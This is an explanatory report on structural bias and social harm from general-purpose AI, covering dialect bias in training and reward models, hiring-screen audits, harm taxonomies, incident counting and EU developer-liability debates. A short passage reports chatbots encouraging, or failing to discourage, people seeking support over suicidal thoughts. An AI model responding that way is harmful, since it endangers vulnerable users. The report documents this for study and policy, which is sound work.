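# Structural bias and social harm from general-purpose AI, and whether developers' safeguards prevent it

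## What general-purpose AI, safeguards and structural bias are

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) includes models that can perform many tasks, such as summarising documents, answering questions and writing code, and the products that companies build on them. The most familiar kind is the large language model, which learns patterns from an enormous collection of text and generates new text in reply to a request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few companies can afford that, but many more organisations use finished models in recruitment, lending, health care, policing and everyday conversation.

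A fault in one widely used model can reach people through thousands of products. Researchers have found that some faults lead models to treat social groups differently. Models have scored job applications differently when only the applicant's name changed, and have given worse answers to people who write in a less prestigious dialect. Researchers, lawmakers and AI developers disagree about how far developers can prevent such harm and whether the law should require them to.

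Software that screens résumés shows how the parts fit together. When an employer receives several hundred applications for a job, the software sends the text of each résumé and the job requirements to a language model. The model returns a score or a recommendation, and a recruiter looks at the applications near the top of the list. The recruiter may make the final decision, but as Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) point out in *Can AI Judge You?*, the software influences which applications get attention and how candidates come across before anyone has looked at them.

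### Model, system and the chain of companies

The language model and the screening software are different things, though people often talk about them as one. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed academic papers, laws and technical standards, found no clear, consistent definition of "AI model" or "AI system", and proposed their own. They define a model as a set of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that specifies how those numbers turn an input into an output. A system is one or more models plus an interface and the configuration that connects everything. By these definitions, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system.

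They classify a borderline part as belonging to the model if it is a component made of trained parameters, and to the system otherwise. An adapter, a small set of extra parameters that a company trains and attaches to an existing model, belongs to the model. The system prompt, the standing instructions that software sends to the model ahead of each request, belongs to the system. A content filter can belong to either, depending on whether its makers trained it or wrote it as a list of rules.

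The distinction between model and system can determine who is responsible for a harm. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court did not fault the underlying model, because components that the developers had added at the system level drew out the behaviour. Sun and colleagues also describe the Italian data protection authority's 2023 ban on ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train its model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures to the product, a change to the system that may well have left the data in the model.

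Screening job applications with a general-purpose model involves five parties. The developer, which trains and releases the model, is its "provider" under Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act. The software vendor that builds the screening product on the model is a "downstream provider", and the employer that uses the product under its own authority is the "deployer". The recruiter who operates the product is the user. The fifth party is the applicant, who chose none of these tools and may not know that a model was involved. One company can fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does when it builds ChatGPT on its own models.

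No party in this chain can examine all of it. Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) note in *Five Considerations to Guide the Regulation of "General Purpose AI"* that downstream firms mostly lack the means to inspect a model's training data or the gaps in its testing. The developer may not know that anyone is using the model to rank nurses or warehouse staff. The model's instructions also come in layers, and each party typically knows only the layer it wrote. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position is Power* that the developer's system prompt takes precedence over the instructions of the company building the application, which take precedence over the user's request.

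### Where bias can enter, and what can stop it

A safeguard is a measure in a model, or in how its developer releases it, that is meant to prevent or reduce harm. Vendors and employers can later add their own checks. Bias can enter at any of these stages, and even before training begins.

Developers start by collecting text, much of it from the web. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 open collections of training text for African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Excluding one purely educational collection, an automatic classifier found the variety in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents. The true share may be lower, because when three native speakers checked a sample from one collection, they found no identifiable features of the variety in more than half of the texts the classifier had picked out. A model trained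 on such a collection has few examples of how a large group of applicants writes. The safeguard at this stage is curation, which means choosing sources for balance and documenting what went in.

Developers then clean the collection, and this safeguard can itself cause harm. The makers of C4, a widely used collection of web text, dropped pages containing any term on a block list. Counts reported by Deas and colleagues imply that the list removed about 8% of all documents, but about 37% of those that a classifier had marked as African American Language. They also examined 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality. Most were more likely to keep text in White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans. A developer can guard against this by comparing what a filter removes from different groups' writing before training starts, but a vendor cannot, because it receives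 the model already trained.

The imbalance carries over into pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) compared the adjustments that pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in Standard American English and one in African American English, would make to a model's parameters. The adjustments within a pair were less alike than those from two unrelated documents in standard English. Yang also changed how the software splits text into pieces before the model processes it, which many people had suspected was the cause, but the gap in accuracy remained. Yang concludes that the disadvantage builds up at every step, so no single fix is likely to remove it.

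Post-training comes next and shapes how the model answers and what it refuses. In the main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is trained further to give answers that would rate well. This makes models more helpful and less offensive, but it also passes on the raters' errors and preferences, as Bengio and colleagues observe. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of bias against African American Language in reward models, adds that outsiders know little about who most of the raters are. Yang found that reward models gave higher values to isolated words of African American English than to standard ones, yet penalised the dialect in full passages of reasoning, though the size of the penalty varied with the task and the model. Developers can recruit a wider range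 of raters and run matched texts through the reward model to look for such penalties. They can also train the model to take account of several viewpoints, though people will still disagree about how to balance them.

A developer's control over misuse also depends on how it releases the model. If it keeps the model on its own servers, it can filter requests and answers and watch for misuse. It gives up much of that control if it publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter.

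The vendor then makes choices that look like minor settings, such as what to put in the system prompt. Neumann and colleagues gave six commercial models information about 50 demographic groups, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. All six described groups with more bias when the information was in the system prompt. When the models ranked candidates for a resource, that placement could also move the rankings further from the baseline. A vendor that adds a line about its typical applicants could therefore shift results unintentionally, and the employer would never see the line.

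The form of the question also affects how models judge candidates. Roy and colleagues tested four models on 210 résumés and found that numerical scores generally tracked real differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail verdicts did. When the software presented two résumés side by side, their order significantly affected which one the models preferred. Vendors can check for all of these effects by auditing the system prompt, varying the order, and scoring candidates separately. They can also specify who may override a rule. In the same experiments, explicit permission rules cut models' compliance with unauthorised requests by insiders from about 65% to 1%.

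The employer comes last, writing the job requirements and deciding who may waive them. Requiring an unbroken work history will count against people who took time out to raise children, even if the model applies the requirement faithfully. Human review, which employers often rely on as a check, is weaker than it sounds. Bengio and colleagues describe "automation bias", the tendency to trust a system more than it deserves, and Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased recommendations from a language model changed the decisions of people reviewing résumés. An audit of outcomes is another kind of check, and *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

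### Structural bias and three kinds of harm

Structural bias is a lasting disadvantage to a group that arises from data, design and institutions together. It can persist even when nobody involved intends it. This differs from a single unfair decision, such as a recruiter rejecting an application because of the applicant's name, because that applicant can try elsewhere and the next recruiter may not share the prejudice.

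Dialect is the clearest example. Drawing on older work in sociolinguistics, Yang writes that governments and schools favour the standard variety of a language, which gives its speakers better economic chances. AI systems trained on the historical record then leave speakers of other varieties open to further discrimination. In the résumé example, the web text, the block list, the raters and the employer's idea of a well-written application may each be slightly biased in the same direction. Correcting one employer's decision about one applicant would not change any of them.

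Shared models add to the problem. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) uses "homogenisation" to mean applying one generic model to many uses where developers once built a model for each. If many employers buy screening software that runs on the same model, an applicant marked down at one firm may be marked down at others too. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists "correlated bias and discrimination" among the factors that could make a model's effects severe. How similar the results are in practice depends on how much vendors' and employers' settings change them.

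One form of harm to a group is allocative harm, which occurs when its members get less of something that others hand out, such as jobs or loans. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports a paired audit of 14 models, in which each model screened applications that matched except for a signal of the applicant's group. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, favoured applicants with white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points, or roughly 200 more applications advanced per 10,000. Nobody could have detected this gap from a single rejection. The newer models in the audit showed either no gap or a gap in favour of Black applicants, which is also unequal treatment.

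Representational harm is harm from how a model portrays a group, whether or not anyone loses a job because of it. Deas and colleagues found that some of the apparent African American Language in C4 came from rap lyrics and companies' social media accounts, and their judges considered more than a quarter of such texts potentially unsuitable for a model to generate. This figure is rough, because the judges agreed little about which texts were stereotyped or unsuitable. A model that learns a dialect from material like this may reproduce a caricature of its speakers.

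A product can also work less well for some people. Yang gave models the same problems in mathematics, algorithms, logic and planning in both standard and African American English. Every family and size of model, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reasoned less well in African American English. A job-seeker who writes in that dialect may therefore get poorer help from a chatbot, even if no employer has made a decision about them. Neumann and colleagues treat unequal quality of service as a type of allocative harm because they consider good service a resource. It is still useful to separate it from other allocative harms, because an audit of hiring decisions would not find it.

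### The two claims

Two claims recur in the debate about these harms. The first is that weaker safeguards lead to more of them, and model tests and usage records can provide evidence about this. The second is that legal obligations on developers are the main protection against them. Whether that is true depends on what companies would do without the law, how well regulators enforce it, and what other protections exist.

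People often argue for the two together. In a brief written to influence the AI Act, Gebru and colleagues argue that the risks of general-purpose models "cannot be effectively mitigated at the application layer", so developers must have duties of their own. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation whose staff helped to lead the work, counted more than 50 signatories besides the main contributors. Gstrein and colleagues report similar reasoning in the European Parliament in 2023, where the aim was to address problems such as language bias early in development, whatever the final use.

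The second claim does not follow from the first. If a broader pool of raters halved the gap between two groups of applicants, safeguards would matter a great deal. But a developer might recruit those raters because vendors required it in their contracts, or because employers who feared discrimination suits would buy only from vendors with good audit results. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that most initiatives to manage AI risk were still voluntary. Barrett and colleagues recommend that each organisation take on the tasks for which it has the information and the capability. Under that rule, the developer would be responsible for the training text and the employer for the job requirements.

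Legal duties could also help where safeguards in the model achieve little. If developers had to tell vendors what text a model was trained on and how well it performed across dialects, vendors could choose and test models better, even if none of the models had become less biased.

The word "safeguards" covers measures with very different aims. The C4 block list was meant to keep offensive text out of the collection, and a weaker list would have kept more of Black Americans' writing in it. Of the 12 companies' safety frameworks that Bengio and colleagues tabulate, only Nvidia's and Cohere's include discrimination among the risks they cover. The others deal mainly with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. A company could strengthen its protections against all of those without changing how its AI ranks job applicants.

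## The categories of societal harm

Lists of AI risks differ in which risks they include and how they group them. Some leave out bias, and others have no clear place for civil liberties, the freedoms that protect people against the state and other powerful bodies. Much of the difference comes from the purpose of each list.

### How the main lists divide the field

The broadest list is the AI Risk Repository, a public database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, it holds more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, in seven domains and 24 subdomains. The discrimination and toxicity domain has three subdomains: unfair discrimination and misrepresentation, exposure to toxic content, and unequal performance across groups. Allocative and representational harm therefore share a subdomain,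 while unequal quality of service has its own. The repository also classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether this is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment.

None of the seven domains is specifically about civil liberties. Privacy shares a domain with security, while surveillance and censorship fall under malicious actors, along with propaganda. That category fits a government that sets out to silence its critics, but it fits less well when police lawfully scan photographs of a demonstration, because people may stay away from the next one even though nobody acted maliciously.

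*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) starts from the people who suffer the harm and sorts harms by the damage done, whatever its cause, into nine types and 69 specific harms. Its working group of more than 25 volunteers drew on over 1,500 cases collected by AIAAIC, which documents AI incidents and controversies, and on charters such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. One type, "human rights and civil liberties", includes discrimination, privacy loss and loss of welfare benefits, as well as restrictions on free expression, assembly, free elections, liberty and due process. Six of the eight other taxonomies in the paper's comparison also cover this type. One of the two that do not, TASRA, is specifically about risks to society as a whole.

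Barrett and colleagues wrote for developers who must decide whether to build or release a model. They ask developers to consider foreseeable effects on individuals, groups and society, and then to look for factors that could make those effects severe or catastrophic. These factors include correlated bias, damage to democratic processes and help with weapons.

Bengio and colleagues divide risks by how they arise into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They use "systemic" for risks that result from the widespread use of highly capable AI across society and the economy. The EU AI Act instead uses the word for large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models.

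These choices affect how to classify the gap of 2.12 percentage points that favoured white-sounding names in GPT-3.5-turbo's résumé screening. In the MIT repository, the gap would count as unfair discrimination. Abercrombie and colleagues let annotators record several harms for one incident, so it could count as both discrimination and "opportunity loss", which they class as a financial harm. Barrett and colleagues would treat it as an effect on a group, and as more serious if many employers used the same model. It doesn't clearly fit any category in the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*.

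### Why the 2026 International AI Safety Report has no section on bias

Earlier editions did cover bias. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had a section on bias and underrepresentation and described them as likely to remain a major challenge "for the foreseeable future". The first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) listed biased outputs among the harms already well established, together with scams, privacy violations and sexual images made without consent. It added that no combination of techniques could fully resolve these problems, and that researchers had recently found subtler forms of discrimination.

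The 2026 edition no longer treats bias as a risk of its own. Bengio and colleagues say that, after consultation, they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. According to a footnote, the 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues chose to focus on questions where the science is least developed and policymakers most need help with uncertainty, and to complement the work of other bodies on fairness and human rights.

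One of those bodies is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members published a preliminary report in July 2026. The United Nations lists "human rights, information & democracy" among the domains it covers.

The change therefore reflects a division of labour, and Bengio and colleagues do not claim that bias has become rare or that developers have fixed it. However, a government or company that used the 2026 report as a checklist would plan for cyberattacks and job losses and could overlook discrimination.

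### Harms that need a malicious user

Seven harms from these lists bear most directly on bias and civil liberties: discrimination, stereotyping, surveillance and loss of privacy, limits on expression, sexual imagery made without consent, false information, and concentration of power. Some occur only when someone misuses the AI. Others arise while everyone uses a product as intended, and a few become visible only across many uses, each of which may look harmless.

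These distinctions resemble Bengio and colleagues' three classes, but "malfunction" does not cover all the harms of ordinary use. For example, a résumé screener can disadvantage parents without malfunctioning if it applies an employer's rule against career breaks.

Sexual imagery made without consent is the clearest case of misuse. Someone gives an image generator a photograph or description of a real person and asks for a sexual picture, which they can share or use for blackmail. The victim may never have used the product. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) likewise class the subjects of deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings of real people) as third parties. Bengio and colleagues consider it well documented that such imagery occurs, but found little systematic data on how common or severe it is.

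False information can also be deliberate. Abercrombie and colleagues cite a robocall in which a computer-generated imitation of Joe Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote. With a model, one person can produce a convincing voice, or thousands of differently worded messages, without a studio or a staff of writers. Models can aid surveillance in a similar way, by sorting and summarising messages so that a small team can watch far more people than it could by reading everything itself.

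The obvious way for developers to intervene in these cases is to block an account or train a model to refuse a request. But refusal depends on recognising the intention behind a request, and some requests look innocent. Someone who asks for a recording of a politician's voice could be planning satire or fraud.

### Harms that arise in ordinary use

Discrimination usually doesn't require a malicious user. A model learns from its training text to associate certain names, dialects or career histories with certain outcomes, and it applies those associations to people for whom they are irrelevant or unfair. The 2024 interim report cites AI systems that showed bias against older job seekers. Discrimination can also deprive people of their liberty if police rely on a system that recognises some groups' faces less accurately. Abercrombie and colleagues point to wrongful arrests that followed from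 flawed facial recognition, although that software is specialised, not general-purpose.

Stereotyping comes from the same associations but appears in what a model writes or draws. If most engineers in its training material are men, the model is likely to make the engineer in a story a man, even when the user expressed no preference. Research cited in the interim report found general-purpose systems producing sexist and gender-stereotyping content. One such story does little damage, and its reader may not notice the stereotype, but the concern is that a popular product repeats it to millions of people.

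A model may violate privacy by memorising personal details from its training text and revealing them to a stranger, or by inferring something private, such as an illness, from remarks that seem unrelated. A product can also collect sensitive data as part of its normal operation, as Facebook's face recognition feature did, leading to a $650 million privacy settlement in Illinois. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) records that Meta shut the feature down in November 2021, eight months after a court approved the settlement. This was another specialised system, but Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT concerned a general-purpose system's use of personal data.

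False information often arises without any intention to deceive. A language model generates a likely continuation of the text it has received, and that continuation can be untrue. Allmendinger and colleagues' examples include Microsoft's Bing Chat, which made things up in extended conversations. The harm depends on what the user does next, and it could be serious if the wrong answer is about a drug dose or the deadline for appealing against an eviction.

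### Harms that appear only in aggregate

Some harms exist only at the scale of a market or a society. Limits on expression can take this form when many people depend on a few companies to find information. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, independent news outlets in Turkey lost 60–80% of their traffic in November 2024 after Google changed its search algorithms. Although no single search result censored anyone and the outlets could still publish whatever they liked, the loss of traffic threatened their income and the freedom of the press.

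The same could happen with chatbots if people come to rely on them for news and a few models determine which outlets get mentioned. Self-censorship is even less visible. Abercrombie and colleagues use the term "chilling effect" for a climate that deters journalists, advocates and judges from speaking out. Someone who believes software is scanning their messages may stop criticising an official even if nobody ever reads them.

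Power becomes concentrated when many others depend on a tool that one company controls. The company's decisions about price, access or content then affect all of them, and they have little means of objecting. The Turkish outlets were in this position too. Market share roughly indicates how far general-purpose AI might create such dependence. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) puts OpenAI's share of chatbot users at around 80% early in 2024 and around 60% by the end of 2025. A large share becomes harmful if the company uses its position in ways that customers and the public cannot resist.

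Harms from misuse and ordinary use can also accumulate into a different kind of harm. One fabricated recording misleads the people who hear it, but thousands can make people doubt genuine recordings too. Similarly, when many employers use the same biased screening, it can shut an applicant out of a whole occupation.

### Why incident counts miss aggregate harm

Most counts of AI harm come from public incident databases, which rely heavily on news coverage. Allmendinger and colleagues combined three of the largest and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Misuse by malicious actors, including fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks, accounted for 43% of these incidents, but its share of the total harm may be different.

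Mengesha and colleagues explain that a harm must pass through several filters before it enters an incident database. Someone must detect it, recognise that AI was responsible and record it. The record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition of an incident. Mengesha and colleagues contrast a fatal self-driving car crash, which passes these filters easily, with a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. Each applicant sees only a refusal, none can afford to challenge it, and no journalist takes an interest. The lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

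Aggregate harms tend to fail at the first two filters. They often have no specific date, and they can be seen only by comparing many cases. They also have several causes. A newspaper may lose readers because of an algorithm, a recession or its own poor journalism, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, acknowledges a similar gap for individuals, since growing dependence on a chatbot or gradual persuasion rarely produces a distinct event to report.

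According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), which analyses how people halt harm from AI, deepfakes and misinformation are more likely to be reported than less visible failures, so the mix of incidents in its database is not representative. People are also unlikely to report a harm if they do not know its cause exists. Li and colleagues surveyed 960 Americans and found that participants were widely aware of problems they could see in a model's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of problems earlier in the process, such as how developers collect data.

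When the databases record more harms, the cause may be that AI has become more harmful, that more people are using it, or that journalists are paying more attention. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in one kind of case, where Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. They searched the AI Incident Database for matching entries, then estimated the true number of such conversations from figures OpenAI had published about ChatGPT, assuming that other chatbots were similar.

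| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful responses as a share of those conversations | 60% | 33% |

Database entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds and the rate fell by nearly half. These estimates are rough, and Mengesha and colleagues calculated a weight of only 59% for the conclusion that use was growing while the rate of harm fell. But the database captured too few cases to show either the scale of the problem or the direction of the rate. Databases can also overcount. A second one, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), returned 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained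 after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles.

Companies' own disclosures do little to fill the gap. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator, to see whether the companies had reported the relevant type of risk before the incident or soon afterwards. They had done so for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that financial risk to the company explains much of the difference. A person who suffers discrimination or a privacy violation can complain or seek compensation, but harm to the public at large rarely gives any individual a claim.

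The size of that contrast depends partly on how broadly the risks are grouped. When Allmendinger and colleagues replaced the MIT repository's 24 subdomains with its seven broad domains, the share of these social harms that companies had never disclosed fell from 98% to 58%. Under the broad domains, a warning that a chatbot might give inaccurate answers counted as disclosing harm to the information ecosystem. A company can therefore appear to have considered a harm to society when it has considered only a fault in its product.

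Other methods can measure some of what the databases miss. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys for harms that have become common, such as sexual deepfakes, and platform data for harms too private to report. Paired audits can measure discrimination in hiring. Self-censorship and concentration of power are harder to measure, because researchers would need to know what people would have said, or which companies would have survived, if the technology had developed differently.

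## The case for putting the main duties on developers

The best-known argument for regulating developers began as a response to a gap in the European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021. The proposal placed most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems, which it defined by their use. These included software for screening résumés or assessing creditworthiness, but not models with no particular purpose. The developer of such a model would take on duties only if it adapted the model for a high-risk use or significantly modified it.

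The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) relays an early objection from ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI. ALLAI warned that the companies using these systems would bear the whole burden of complying, which could stifle innovation. In April 2023, Timnit Gebru, Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West and others made a fuller case in *Five Considerations to Guide the Regulation of "General Purpose AI"*. They wanted the law to extend beyond chatbots, and their definition included any model versatile enough for a variety of high-risk uses, such as statistical models that can predict health risks from hospital data or allocate welfare benefits.

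### The argument in five steps

The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Some risks originate in the developer's choices about data and design. (Empirical.)
2. These risks carry over into the products that other companies build on the model, whatever the products are for. (Empirical.)
3. Those companies lack the access and the resources to remove the risks. (Empirical.)
4. A developer with no legal duties can profit from the products while disclaiming responsibility, so it has little reason to reduce the risks itself. (Empirical, as a prediction about incentives.)
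5. The law should therefore place duties on the developer, starting before release. (A judgement about what the law should do.)

Step 1 has the strongest support. Gebru and colleagues cite research in which models produced hate speech against minorities and reproduced phone numbers, addresses and medical documents from their training data. They also describe how a company might scrape people's photographs without consent, and how a facial recognition tool trained on them might then misidentify suspects from a racial minority. The police force using the tool would have had no say in how the company collected the photographs.

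In step 2, Gebru and colleagues make a bolder claim, that the harms "will ensue regardless of how downstream actors retool the GPAI [general-purpose AI] model." They add that fine-tuning (training a finished model further for a particular task) can produce unfair results that nobody anticipated. They see a model's versatility as a reason to regulate it early, because no one can list all its future uses.

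The case for putting the main duties on developers is stronger for some risks than for others. A model that has memorised a patient's address could reveal it in a poetry app as easily as in a medical one. But a vendor can delete applicants' names before sending résumés to a model, which removes one trigger for bias while leaving others, such as dialect. In experiments by Neumann and colleagues, moving demographic information into the system prompt changed how biased the answers were, which also suggests that the amount of harm depends partly on choices made after the developer has finished the model.

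Step 3 combines two different weaknesses of downstream firms. They lack access to the model's data and testing, and many are far smaller than the developer. Their size is hard to change, but their access depends on what developers choose or are obliged to hand over. A law could address poor access by requiring developers to fix the fault or to supply enough information for someone else to deal with it.

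Step 4 concerns what developers would do if the law did not regulate them. The AI Now Institute warns that they could "profit from a distant downstream application while evading any corresponding responsibility". Gebru and colleagues expected developers to concentrate on unbranded, general-purpose products that other firms would sell under their own names, leaving those firms to answer to the regulator.

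Even if the first four steps are true, step 5 also needs the moral principle that whoever controls a risk should answer for it. Gebru and colleagues rely on this principle when they call it unreasonable for developers to claim immunity for choices that only developers could make. Few people would reject the principle outright. The disputes are mostly about how much of the risk developers control, and what the downsides of making them answer for it would be.

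### Why a disclaimer should not end a developer's duties

By 2023 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, had proposed some duties for the original developers. A developer could avoid them if its instructions "explicitly excluded all high-risk uses" and it had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. It might therefore have avoided these duties just by adding a sentence to its documentation that ruled out recruitment, lending and the other high-risk uses.

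Gebru and colleagues objected that such a disclaimer changes nothing in the model. If the training text contains few examples of a dialect, the developer can discover this and test for the consequences without knowing who will use the model or why. Letting developers avoid responsibility with a disclaimer would remove their incentive to look. Gebru and colleagues compared the disclaimer to privacy notices, which rarely tell people much about what happens to their data, and expected people to be even less informed about a model with countless possible uses. The disclaimer would also shift liability to firms that are less able to find the fault.

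Developers' contracts at the time support part of this. Fernandez (2023), in *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*, compared the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five companies offered their services "as is", disclaimed warranties such as quality or accuracy, and excluded liability for most types of damage. Four also capped their liability at $200 or less, or at the price the customer had paid. A rejected job applicant never agreed to those terms, but they could still prevent a vendor that compensated the applicant from recovering the money from the developer.

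Developers disclaimed responsibility in the contracts, but this does not show that they neglected safety as a result. OpenAI warned in its GPT-4 documentation, which Fernandez quotes, that the model could represent "various societal biases", so the company had looked for the problem without a legal duty to do so.

The final AI Act did much of what Gebru and colleagues wanted. According to the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, the Act regulates general-purpose AI at the model level. It requires transparency from every provider and adds further duties for the riskier models that take the most computing power to train.

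A disclaimer can still release a company from one duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, which gives the rule as amended in July 2026, a vendor that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one becomes the provider of the new system. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

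This exemption is narrower than the one in the Council's draft because it ends only the duty to help with that system. Another paragraph of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the supplier of the underlying model, covering information, technical access and other assistance. That paragraph has no exception for disclaimers, although a small vendor may have little influence over the agreement's terms.

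### The warning about narrow benchmarks

Gebru and colleagues also worried that lawmakers would accept the principle but use a poor test to judge compliance. A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of examples, and a good average can hide bad results for a small group. For example, a facial recognition system might correctly identify 99% of 900 faces from a majority group and 80% of 100 faces from a minority. Its overall accuracy of 97.1% would pass a legal threshold of 95%, even though it makes mistakes 20 times as often with minority faces.

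They found few agreed measures for newer systems such as language models, and no stable standard that captured the full range of harms. They asked for standard documentation of data and testing, evaluations covering many groups and types of stereotype, and consultation with people outside the industry. Without documentation, they argued, regulators would have little information to act on.

They also acknowledged that the right way to evaluate bias depends on the country, locality and application, which makes it harder to rely on developers alone. A developer can test how its model handles African American English. But it is unlikely to know which surnames, schools or districts reveal an applicant's background in every town where an employer might use the model, so someone closer to the decision has to supply that knowledge.

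### How other advocates divide the duties

The Mozilla Foundation, one of the organisations that signed the 2023 brief, took a similar position in its own work on the draft Act. It wanted duties to fall on "those actors best placed to meet them", including the original developers and the companies adapting their models for high-risk uses. It opposed giving all the duties to either group. It also warned that some proposals could discourage open-source releases and burden community projects, whose openness gives researchers better access to the models.

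After the EU's AI Act had passed, Liberties, a Berlin-based organisation with member groups in 19 European countries, argued in its submission *Future-Proof AI Act* (2024) that developers of general-purpose systems above a certain size or level of use should also meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These include data governance, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Its main reason was that opacity conceals bias, and it rejected trade secrecy as a blanket excuse for withholding information about training data.

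Liberties also called on companies to filter training data for bias and hate, and to disclose the standards they used. Disclosure matters because filtering can go wrong, and outsiders can only find an effect like the C4 block list's on Black Americans' writing if they know how a developer cleaned its data. Liberties also wanted bias to be a target of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which later divided developers in 2025.

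But much of the same submission is about governments. Liberties wants limits on what public authorities may do as well as stronger duties on developers. It objects to exceptions in the Act that let police use live facial recognition in public places and some forms of predictive policing. Better training data would not remove those exceptions, and a more accurate system might make the surveillance more effective.

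### Strict liability

Testing and documentation are meant to prevent harm, while liability makes someone pay for it afterwards, which also gives them a reason to prevent it. In a typical claim based on fault, the injured person must prove that they suffered damage and that the defendant's fault caused it. The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 kept these requirements but made them easier to meet. Courts could order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and could presume the causal link in some circumstances.

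Fernandez, writing for the Future of Life Institute, argued that this would still leave most people harmed by general-purpose AI unable to win their claims, and proposed strict liability, which does not require the injured person to prove fault. Claimants cannot see how a model works, and courts have no accepted standard of care by which to judge its developer. In patent cases judges can ask experts to explain the technology, but with large neural networks even the experts struggle to explain a particular output. Fernandez also feared that small European vendors would be the main targets of lawsuits over faults in models they did not build.

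There is also an economic argument for strict liability. If a developer's precautions cut the expected harm from a product from €10 million to €4 million, and a court considers those precautions adequate, a fault-based rule leaves victims to bear the remaining €4 million. Under strict liability the developer pays it, and will release the product only if the expected profit is larger. Strict liability therefore affects how widely a company releases a risky product, as well as how carefully it builds it. Critics could reply that developers do not capture all the benefits of their products, so making them bear all the costs could keep some useful products off the market.

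Under Fernandez's scheme, the developer, vendor and deployer would be jointly liable, so the injured person could recover the full amount and the companies could settle their shares later. Contracts could not limit what they owed. A developer's published warnings would serve as evidence that it knew of a risk, and so affect its share. This rule could backfire, because a company that expects its warnings to be used against it may publish fewer.

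Another part of the proposal centered on discrimination. National laws differ on compensation for "immaterial" harms, which have no obvious price, so Fernandez wanted the proposal to cover them. Someone discriminated against by a credit-scoring system might be able to claim in France or Spain, where courts treat material and immaterial damage alike, but not in Germany or Italy, where a statute must expressly allow the claim.

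Under strict liability, claimants would still have to prove that the system caused their harm, which is especially difficult for bias. GPT-3.5-turbo's screening favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. If the model rejected 7,000 out of 10,000 applicants with Black-sounding names, it would have rejected about 6,788 at the rate for white-sounding names. The gap would account for roughly 212 rejections, or 3% of the total, so no applicant could show that theirs was probably one of them. A collective claim would be more likely to succeed because it could rely on the overall pattern. EU law already allows such actions in consumer cases, and they would have covered claims under the proposed directive.

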